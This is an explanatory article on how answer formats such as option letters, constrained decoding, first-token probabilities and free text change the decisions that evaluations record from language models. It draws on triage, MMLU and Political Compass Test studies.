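# Free-text and structured answers in language-model evaluations: does the answer format change the decision being measured?

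## How a decision is read out of a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on large collections of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To evaluate a model, researchers give it a fixed set of questions or situations and record how it responds. Some evaluations measure knowledge, using exam questions that have a right answer. Others measure decisions, such as whether a model sends a patient to hospital, which side it takes on a political question, or which action it picks in a simulated military crisis.

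A language model responds in text, but an evaluator needs data, usually one entry per question that a program can count. The readout is the procedure that turns the text into that entry. It includes the words in the prompt that ask for a particular kind of answer, the software that picks the model's words, and the program or person that interprets them. Broadly, the output is either free text, which the model writes in its own words, or structured output, which follows a form fixed in advance, such as a letter, an action from a list or a JSON object (JSON is a notation in which programs exchange labelled fields). Both are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets of the field, and found free response in 46.4% of them, multiple choice in 40.0%, answers of a few words in 38.5% and formats such as JSON in 21.1%. Many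 benchmarks mixed several formats.

The choice of answer format can decide the result. In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues then gave five other models one asthma case, 25 times with lettered answers and 25 times with free text (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). Three of the five chose emergency care in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they wrote freely. On the original study's full set of 60 cases, free text did slightly worse than the lettered format, so the direction of the effect can vary.

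### From probabilities to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the step to social scientists as an enlarged logistic regression:

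P(next token = t_i | text) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

Here h is a list of numbers the model computes from the text so far, w_i is a list of learned weights for token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one.

Software then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable one. Under sampling, it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

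The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. If "No" has probability 0.6 as the first token and the end marker has probability 0.1 after it, the complete answer "No" has probability 0.06. Each token's probability also depends on everything the model has already written, so a paragraph of reasoning before the answer shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. A format that leaves no room for that reasoning removes the shift.

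### Four readouts

The readout that takes the least compute, the first-token readout, needs no generated text. The evaluator shows the model a question with options A to D and records whichever letter has the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. Evaluators often rescale the four probabilities so that they sum to one, as *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does in its study of how the order of question, options and context affects answers. A related method scores the full text of each option. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens and corrects for its length. This works only for open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, so the same evaluation uses generated text for closed models.

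The first-token readout assumes that the model gives its answer in the first token of its reply. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways this assumption fails. The reply may begin with a token that isn't one of the answer letters, as in "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is "I". Or it may begin with an answer letter that isn't the model's choice, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C.

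Another readout relies on a format instruction, the part of the prompt that asks for a given form of answer. These instructions vary in strictness. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used four versions: one told the model to select one of the listed options, another added that it should give only a single letter, another that it should start its answer with a letter, and the last showed a sample question with its answer. An instruction may also explicitly require a forced choice, meaning one of the listed options with no refusal, hedge or condition. The original triage prompt did this by telling the model to pick the best option even where it would normally ask a clarifying question. An instruction changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities, but the model can still disobey it by opening its reply with "Sure" or declining to answer.

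Constrained decoding enforces a required output format by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break it. Function calls and other exchanges between models and programs often depend on this method, because a program that expects a JSON object cannot use a paragraph of prose.

The remaining readout lets the model write freely, then uses a parser, which can be a program or a second model, to extract the decision. The simplest parsers search for a string such as "the answer is B". *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), an assessment of cognitive biases in language models, uses a more elaborate parser. It finds parts of the reply that resemble an answer option, checks whether the words around each are positive or negative, and takes the option with the best combined score as the model's choice. Many evaluators now use a judge model, a second language model that reads the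 reply and assigns it to a category, but it can also make errors.

These methods can also be combined. In two-pass generation, the model first answers freely, and a second call puts that answer into the required form. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) includes this approach among its test conditions.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

The software behind constrained decoding tracks how far the output has got in the required form and works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Only then does it pick a token. Lee and colleagues write the rule in one line, here with slightly changed symbols:

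p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is allowed]

In this formula, x_t is the token at step t and x_<t is all the text before it. The last factor is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on such methods, contrasts masks, which remove continuations altogether, with prompts, which only change their probabilities. In the paper's account, a mask's guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers.

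An unconstrained model asked to choose between A and B might answer "it depends" 50% of the time, A 30% and B 20%. If an evaluator allows only A and B, the mask rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, giving A 60% (0.30 / 0.50) and B 40% (0.20 / 0.50). The recorded result is a moderate preference for A, and it omits the model's most frequent answer. The result would be the same if the model had answered "it depends" 95% of the time, A 3% and B 2%. The first-token readout rescales the letter probabilities in the same way. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) analyses scoring over a fixed set of options and notes that renormalising over the permitted set discards all other probability mass.

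Instructing the model to pick A or B need not produce the same 60/40 split. The instruction changes the prompt, so the model computes new probabilities and may not divide the hesitant 50% between A and B in proportion to their original shares. If all of it went to B, the result would be 30% A and 70% B, and the majority answer would change from A to B.

How many answers a mask rules out depends on the type of constraint it applies. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) distinguish format constraints, which fix the shape of the output, from validity constraints, which also limit its values. Under a format constraint, a JSON object with an open "decision" field can still contain "it depends on the patient's age", but a validity constraint that allows only "treat" or "refer" in that field rules this answer out.

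The arithmetic is less straightforward when an answer is longer than one token. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 40% of the time and with "No" 60% of the time. It always stops after "Yes", but it stops after "No" only 10% of the time and otherwise continues "No, unless...". The evaluator accepts only a bare "Yes" or a bare "No".

One way to restrict a model to valid answers is to let it write complete answers and discard the invalid ones. "Yes" has probability 0.40 and the bare "No" 0.06, so the valid answers total 0.46 and divide into 87% Yes and 13% No. Constrained decoding instead masks invalid tokens at each step. "Yes" and "No" are both valid first tokens, so they keep their probabilities of 40% and 60%. After "No", the mask blocks the comma and the model must stop, so the final split is also 40% Yes and 60% No.

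| Complete answer | Model left alone | Only complete valid answers kept | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| "No" | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| "No, unless..." | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The two restrictions select different answers, although the model, the prompt and the permitted answers are the same. The conditional answer, which makes the decision depend on information the model does not yet have, starts with the same token as a valid answer, so the mask turns it into that answer. In the A-or-B case, the two restrictions would have selected the same answer, because "it depends" differs from A and B at the first token.

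Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Parser Already Knows*. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, and a model with no preference between digits should give each of them a probability of 1/17. Under token masking, 00000 gets 1/2, because half of all runs start with 0 and can then only continue with zeros. The mask checks whether the text is valid so far but doesn't account for how likely the model was to finish it validly. The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without the mask, would produce a valid output. For the yes-or-no question, that chance is 1 after "Yes" and 0.1 after "No", so the weights become 0.40 and 0.06, and normalizing them recovers the 87% and 13%.

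Nobody can compute that chance exactly for realistic grammars, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. Rejection sampling is a simpler alternative that draws whole outputs and discards the invalid ones. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), constrained decoding arose because rejection sampling is inefficient. Masking is not, in general, equivalent to conditioning the model on a valid complete output. This is now a standard result, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) includes it as a formal remark.

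The sequence-level and token-level figures measure different things, and neither fully represents the model's decision, because both omit the qualified answer that the model gives more than half the time. The sequence-level figures, which come from keeping whole answers, show what the model says when it answers without conditions, which in this case is 46% of the time. The token-level figures, which come from masking tokens, show which way the reply was leaning before the software cut off its qualification. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model is inclined to refuse may well prefer the token-level figures.

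Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the prompt and reasoning held fixed, a mask cannot lower accuracy as long as the correct answer remains allowed. The mask divides the probability of the correct answer by the share of probability on legal tokens at each step, and since no share exceeds one, the result can only stay level or rise. In the example, the probability of a correct "No" rises from 0.06 to 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.60. The proof counts any answer that does not fit the required form as incorrect, even without the mask. That is reasonable for arithmetic problems, but if the best answer to the question is "No, unless...", the mask rules out the correct answer and lowers its probability from 54% to zero.

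### Three ways to change a result

The format effect is the difference in the recorded result when the same content is answered in two formats. A readout can cause this effect by changing the reasoning that comes before the answer. If the decision is the first field in a JSON object, the model must state it before writing any reasons. Requiring brackets and field names also changes the prompt, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether such requirements reduce accuracy.

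A readout can also remove a refusal, a question to the user, or conditional advice that the model would otherwise have given. The model may process the case exactly as it would in free text, but with fewer possible answers.

The readout can also misclassify the answer. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, the prompt quotes a reading-comprehension item with lettered options and then asks how many readers in a hundred would get it right. The tested models answered the quoted item first, but the scorer still read a forecast from that first position, using its own list of permitted numbers. For three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49, where AUC measures how well a forecast ranks cases and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply, so that the forecast belonged at the scored position, the average AUC rose to 0.62. Part of the models'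 apparent failure to forecast therefore came from scoring the wrong position.

Only altered reasoning and removed answers change the model's behaviour, meaning the text it writes. Misclassification happens after the text is written, so an evaluator who kept the replies can correct the record with a better parser, without querying the model again. For example, if a parser misreads a health chatbot's test replies, the advice the chatbot gives patients doesn't change. But if the format changed the reasoning or removed an answer, the evaluator can't recover from the stored reply what the model would otherwise have written. The first-token readout uses the same arithmetic as a mask, but on an unchanged prompt it only inspects probabilities and doesn't have the model write anything, so its errors count as misclassification.

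Comparing two formats does not by itself show which of these has happened. The usual design has matched arms, experimental conditions that share the same content and differ only in the answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used such arms and note that, because each format elicits a separate response, their design cannot fully separate a change in the recommendation from a change in how it is scored. Evaluators can hold more fixed by keeping the prompt and switching only the mask on and off, or by keeping the replies and changing only the parser.

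### Realistic conditions and reliable extraction

Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble those in which people use the model. The term comes from psychology, where researchers worried that behaviour in a laboratory might not predict behaviour outside it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide it into three parts: the content that goes into the model, the task it performs, and the context of the interaction. To test the effect of context, they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface that researchers use and the chat window that the public uses. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface, though they could match the model versions only approximately, so version differences may explain some of the gap. Still,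 requiring the model to answer with a letter changes the interaction more than the access route does.

Whether free text or structured output has more ecological validity depends on how the model is used. Free text is realistic when a person with chest pain types a message and reads a paragraph in reply. But a model that works inside a company's software may have to return a JSON object every time, and a free-text test would be artificial for that use.

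Parsing reliability is how dependably a parser recovers the decision from a reply. Its two measures are the share of replies from which the parser extracts an answer and how often that answer agrees with a careful human reading. In the chat-window study, the parser extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98.7% of the 1,280 items they checked, mostly ones it had marked wrong or unreadable. Most of those questions had a letter or a number as the answer, and opinions are harder to parse. On survey questions, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that string matching classified 55% of replies correctly, while a 7-billion-parameter model not trained for the task classified 35% correctly. The same model reached 99% after training on about a thousand hand-labelled replies.

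Evaluators give equally sensible reasons for leaving the answer format open and for constraining it. *The Bias is in the Details* leaves it open to keep the setting naturalistic, so it has to infer the model's choice by matching phrases and sentiment. *Lost in the Prompt Order* avoids free generation because it needs complex parsing and may yield invalid outputs, so it measures preferences between four letters that the model might never have written if it had answered freely. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure the effect of format constraints and to validate their parsers, which helps reveal both problems but does not remove them. For example, if a model's natural answer is "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse", a parser has to place it on a scale that the model did not use, while forcing the model to choose a letter records an unambiguous answer that no patient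 would have received.

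## Option letters: the first-token probability against the written answer

Researchers began reading letter probabilities when most language models could not follow instructions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, explain why the method suited those models. BERT did not write replies, so researchers gave it a final layer that assigned probabilities only to the permitted answers. T5 had trained on language tasks in many formats and was good at producing an option letter. GPT-3 could continue any text, but it followed instructions poorly, which made its continuations hard to interpret as answers. Comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the word "Answer:" still gave a usable result.

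The method stayed in use after those models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used it in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* because the mainstream evaluation software of the time did, including the original code for MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. By then developers were training models to hold conversations, so the option letter with the highest first-token probability could differ from the answer the model would write.

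### Two comparisons from 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened in six open-weight chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each model every opinion question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. For every question, they recorded the most probable first letter, then generated the model's written reply with greedy decoding.

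The trained classifier described earlier identified which option each written reply to the opinion questions chose. One annotator had labelled 2,070 replies for it, and a second had reviewed the labels. The accuracy of string matching varied widely between models. It was right for 72% of the replies from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 25% of those from the 7-billion-parameter version, so using it would have made the smaller model look far more erratic than it was.

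*Look at the Text* followed two months later, with an overlapping team. It covered MMLU only, added Google's Gemma 7B, and used a classifier that also recognised refusals, "I don't know" and claims that no option was correct. The two papers give these results for MMLU, where both instructed the model to give only a single letter:

| Model | Top letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
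|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% (43.1% in the later paper) |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the relation between the columns matters more now than the percentages. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two readouts give almost the same accuracy but disagree on one question in ten. Disagreements can leave accuracy almost unchanged because some turn a wrong answer into a right one, others do the reverse, and many replace one wrong answer with another. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two readouts are interchangeable. An evaluation of decisions often has no right answers, and each disagreement changes the decision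 it records.

Gemma's first-token accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although its written answers are right half the time. This is partly because Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. Llama 2 began with a space, which made the letter the second. Reading the first token in these replies simply misclassifies the answer. Wang and colleagues also tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. This made the results slightly more robust and removed some of the difference, but the written answers still did better.

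On the opinion questions, the mismatch fell with model size in the Llama 2 family, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Stricter instructions reduced it in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but the instruction with a sample question was an exception. The sample ended in "Answer: C", and the first-token readout for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was C about 85% of the time, against 32% when the model was simply told to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample letter shifted the first-token probabilities much more than the replies.

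Refusals account for a large part of the mismatch on opinion questions, but not all of it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused about half of these questions, yet the first-token readout often recorded an opinion instead, even though "Refused" was one of the lettered options. The same model declined all 895 questions in the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU. Its written answers therefore score zero there, while the first-token readout still produces letters, some of which are marked correct. Those letters may be informative to someone studying what the model has learned about moral judgements. But most opinion surveys study what the model does when a user asks, and the user would never see those answers.

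### One mismatch, step by step

*My Answer is C* opens with an example in which the most probable letter is C but the written answer is A. To see how this can happen, suppose the prompt asks for a single letter, but the model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and with a letter only 10% of the time. These percentages are invented, but some responses did open this way under that instruction. When asked how American colleges compare with those of other developed nations, one model began, "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question, I would answer:".

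| Option | Probability as first token | Rescaled over the four letters | Probability after the "Sure" opening | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| C | 4% | 40% | 15% | 17.5% |
| D | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |

The first-token readout records C. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "Sure", continues to the point where a letter is due, and writes A. The last column combines both routes: for A, 3% plus 90% of 70% makes 66%. (This assumes that an opening letter is always the model's answer.)

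The letter probabilities are accurate, but they describe only the rare replies that open with a letter, and those replies may favour a different option from the rest. An evaluator who reported the letters' combined probability, here only 10%, alongside the result would at least know what share of the model's replies it covered.

### Reordered options and misspelled questions

A readout should also give the same result when a question changes in ways that don't matter. Wang and colleagues introduced typing errors, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

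H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of runs that gave answer i. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options. To separate the effect of a misspelling from that of option order, the options were shuffled five times for each misspelled version and the majority answer was used.

Reordering the options had the largest effect. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, entropy was 1.04 under the first-token readout and 0.68 for written answers, and for Gemma it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer, both readouts gave 0.52. Spelling errors produced the same pattern with lower entropy. When the researchers added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to each question, the first-token answer changed on nearly 70% of questions in the worst case, far more often than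 the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter.

Some of this stability comes from refusals, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. On Moral Scenarios, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed no bias towards any letter in its written answers, because it never chose one. Refusals probably also contributed to its consistency on opinion questions in the earlier paper. But they can't explain all of the stability, since Gemma rarely answered outside the given options and its written answers were still much steadier than its letter probabilities.

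### Preference for a letter, preference for its content

Reordering the options matters so much partly because models tend to choose particular letters. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo was most accurate when the answer was always C (74.2%) and least accurate when it was always D (60.9%). Models from the same family, trained on the same data, tended to choose different letters.

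Shuffling the contents while the letters stay in place separates the two preferences. Zheng and colleagues assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P(content next to that letter)

On a question with two options, "treat" and "refer", a model might lean 60/40 towards the letter A and 55/45 towards "treat". If "treat" is option A, multiplying the two preferences gives 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 for A and 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 for B, so A gets 65% after rescaling. If the options are swapped, the products are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B, and A still gets 55%. Because the model picks A in both orders, an evaluator who used only the first would record a clear preference for treating, and one who used only the second would record a preference for referring.

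Averaging over the two orders gives "treat" (65% + 45%) / 2, or about 55%, which recovers the weak preference for the content. Running all 24 orders of four options would take a lot of compute, so evaluators usually rotate the contents through four orders in which each content appears once with each letter. Zheng and colleagues propose a correction that takes less compute, PriDe. It estimates the letter preference from rotations of a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. The correction assumes that a model's preference for a letter doesn't depend on the content beside it. It also doesn't show what the model would have written after an opening such as "Sure". In *Look at the Text*, where more than half of the top letters differed from the written answers, the written answers had less letter bias than the corrected probabilities.

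Rotating the contents can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because option A is normally listed first. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in another test removed them. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four figures as their measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests that the letters caused the bias. Results for other models were less clear. LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, so its preference was partly for positions.

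Option letters can also bias written answers. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in text before choosing, its bias fell only from 5.5 to 4.5. Even when a parser reads such a reply correctly, it can record a choice that the letter influenced.

The same bias appears when the letters stand for actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated two-player games with two actions, A and B. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, then told the model to reply with only a letter. The researchers estimated from the model's internal activity what it expected its opponent to do, and calculated the best action given that expectation. When the best action was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best action was B, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely from game to game. When the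 researchers listed B before A, the extra probability stayed with the letter A rather than moving to the first action listed.

In these games the letter affects the decision, since the model's whole reply is the letter it picks. Writing the opponent's expected behaviour into the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it. An evaluator who always assigns the letter A to "escalate", or to "send to hospital" in triage cases, could therefore mistake a bias toward A for a policy of choosing that action.

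### What letter probabilities are still good for

A probability readout needs no parser, which removes one source of error and the work of labelling thousands of replies. It also gives a graded value from a single pass through the model, whereas a written answer of "B" looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses first-token values for this reason. It turns the letters' scores into a distribution over judgements, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It also shuffles letters and labels to reduce order bias. Without access to probabilities, an evaluator has to sample many replies and count them. For example, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to approximate one distribution.

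The original reason for the method also still applies to models that don't follow instructions. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on web pages from individual volunteers' search histories, to see whether each copy would answer knowledge questions as its volunteer had. Training on running text teaches a model to continue text and can erode its ability to follow instructions. On a control set, letter readouts for the trained copies were at chance. The researchers instead used the length-corrected score for the text of each option, here an average over its n tokens:

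score(option) = (1/n) Σ_t log p(token t | question, earlier tokens of the option)

On the same control set, this readout was correct 70 to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *JET* (2026) also scores the text of each candidate answer, arguing that option labels are arbitrary.

Content scoring has a bias of its own, because some phrases are probable whatever the question. Wigbels and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each option's score after a neutral prompt that contained only the German word for "Answer:". This changed one of their main results. Training on a volunteer's reading had appeared to raise the share of questions on which model and volunteer agreed by 5 percentage points, but after the correction the change was −0.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The apparent gain came from how probable certain phrases were regardless of the question.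 Zheng and colleagues found that most models scored lower when option contents were compared without letters, so content scoring is better suited to models that can't use letters than to models in general.

### Reasoning models and current practice

No published study seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison, question by question, on the leading models of 2026. One obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, could obtain letter probabilities from open models and, for the 20 most likely tokens, from GPT-4o, but not from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1 through the services it used. It compares the letter a model generates with the most probable letter at the same position. These can differ only through random sampling, so agreement between them would not show whether the first-token probabilities match the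 written answer when a reply opens with a word such as "Sure".

A mismatch also means something different for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on school science questions. Scoring the letters immediately after the prompt measures which letter would come next, before the model has written the reasoning that leads to its final answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence, noting that a first-token probability is not the probability of the final answer line that a reasoning model writes.

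*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to mathematics problems with each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The version of Gemma 4 31B trained to follow instructions put nearly all its probability on one token, but its solutions were correct about as often when they began with any of the others. In the version without that training, correctness fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth. The problems had no option letters, so the result only suggests, indirectly, that the first token of a trained model's reply may mostly determine how the reply begins in newer models.

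We therefore can't assume that the 2024 mismatch rates apply to current models, whose rates could be higher or lower. Among the older models, the mismatch shrank as they became better at starting with the requested letter, and a current model that answers immediately with just a letter may show very little. If a model reasons first, disagreement between its first-token letter and its final answer is expected.

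An evaluator could read the letter probabilities at the end of the reasoning, where they should agree closely with the written answer. But they probably lose much of their value as a graded measure, because a model that has just written "so it must be C" will put nearly all its probability on C, however close the decision was earlier. To recover the uncertainty, the evaluator has to sample the whole chain of reasoning many times and extract an answer from each sample.

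That requires a parser again, and a poorly designed one can repeat the first-token error on finished text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes a rule that takes the first character of a reply as the answer if it is a valid option letter, and searches the later lines only if it isn't. Applied literally, the rule would score a reply that opens with "Based on" as B.

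## The Political Compass Test, answered with and without being forced

A model that declines to take a side on a political question may have given a considered reply, whereas declining to answer an exam question is a failure. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has no neutral option for such a reply. It has 62 one-sentence statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". For each one, the person taking the test selects "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The website adds up the weighted answers and places the person on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Negative numbers mean left and libertarian, so (−5, −5) is clearly both.

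By early 2023, researchers were giving the test to language models, and most of these researchers placed GPT-3.5 among the left-wing libertarians. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how much such placements depend on requiring the model to answer. They searched three databases and found 12 articles that used the test to evaluate a language model. Ten used prompts designed to make the model always pick one of the four options. The other two let the model write a reply and used a classifier to decide whether the reply agreed with the statement.

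Some researchers used more than the prompt to force an answer. According to Röttger and colleagues, Rozado's 2024 study of 24 models sent each question up to ten times until a valid answer came back, and picked an answer at random if none did. A model that refused every question would still have been assigned a full set of answers. Random answers should pull its position towards the centre of the map, where a reader couldn't distinguish it from a model with moderate views.

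The review also contains an unplanned comparison of formats. Four of the 12 articles list the same version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003. A forced-choice study that tested only this version placed it at about (−5, −5). Of the two studies that used a classifier on free replies, one placed it at about (0, −4), in the centre on economics, and the other at (2, 3), which is right-wing and authoritarian. But the studies also differed in other ways. The one that reported (2, 3) had translated the test into Bangla, and in the forced-choice study the researcher typed the prompts into the ChatGPT website.

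### Valid answers, with and without pressure

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options, without telling them to pick one. A string-matching program counted a reply as valid if it named exactly one option. The researchers then repeated the test with four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth also said that the user's grandmother would otherwise die.

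| Model | Valid answers, unforced | Effect of the forcing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers under the mildest |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the first two, stopped answering under threats |
| Llama 2 70B | Between the other two Llama 2 models | Same as Llama 2 13B |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Same as Llama 2 13B |
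| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | One answer out of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | None | At least 80.6% valid, more with stronger pressure |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Most valid answers under the mildest |
| GPT-4, both versions | None | Few or no valid answers under any |

The forcing instruction therefore affects which models an evaluator can place on the compass. The threat about the job produces a full set of answers from the first Mistral model and almost a full set from the later version of GPT-3.5, but very few from GPT-4 or Llama 2. These figures count only whether a model chose an option, so they don't show whether it chose the same option under different instructions.

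Two of the researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced condition. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 replies and for one side in 22.

These 22 replies are partly a parsing problem, since a parser that read the arguments could have recorded a leaning. The 63 balanced replies, however, are answers that the test has no category for. An instruction to pick one of the four options replaces each of them with an answer the model had not given.

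### Reworded questions and written opinions

The next experiment kept the four options and the threat about the job, and changed only the question before the statement. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical wordings on the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the statements. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) with "perceive" and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Each of these shifts was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 map, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout.

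Individual answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. The answer format stayed the same in these comparisons, so an evaluator who compares two formats using one wording of each would find some reversals even if the format made no difference.

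In the last experiment, the researchers removed the answer options and asked for free text. Ten prompts each described a situation in which someone states an opinion, such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or answering a reporter in the street. The prompts still told the model to take a clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4 as the judge model. It read each statement and reply, then answered in one word whether the reply agreed or disagreed. The researchers counted any other output as "neither". To check the judge, two of them labelled 200 replies by hand. Its labels matched theirs for 99% of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's. The check is less demanding than it looks, because most of the 200 replies disagreed with the statement and a program that always returned "disagree" would have scored 79%, but the judge did much better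 than that.

Röttger and colleagues then compared the majority answer over the ten multiple-choice wordings with the majority over the ten open-ended prompts. GPT-3.5 went from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. No statement moved the other way. On one of the 23, Mistral agreed under every multiple-choice wording and disagreed under every open-ended prompt. This reversal is much harder to attribute to wording than the one on sex outside marriage.

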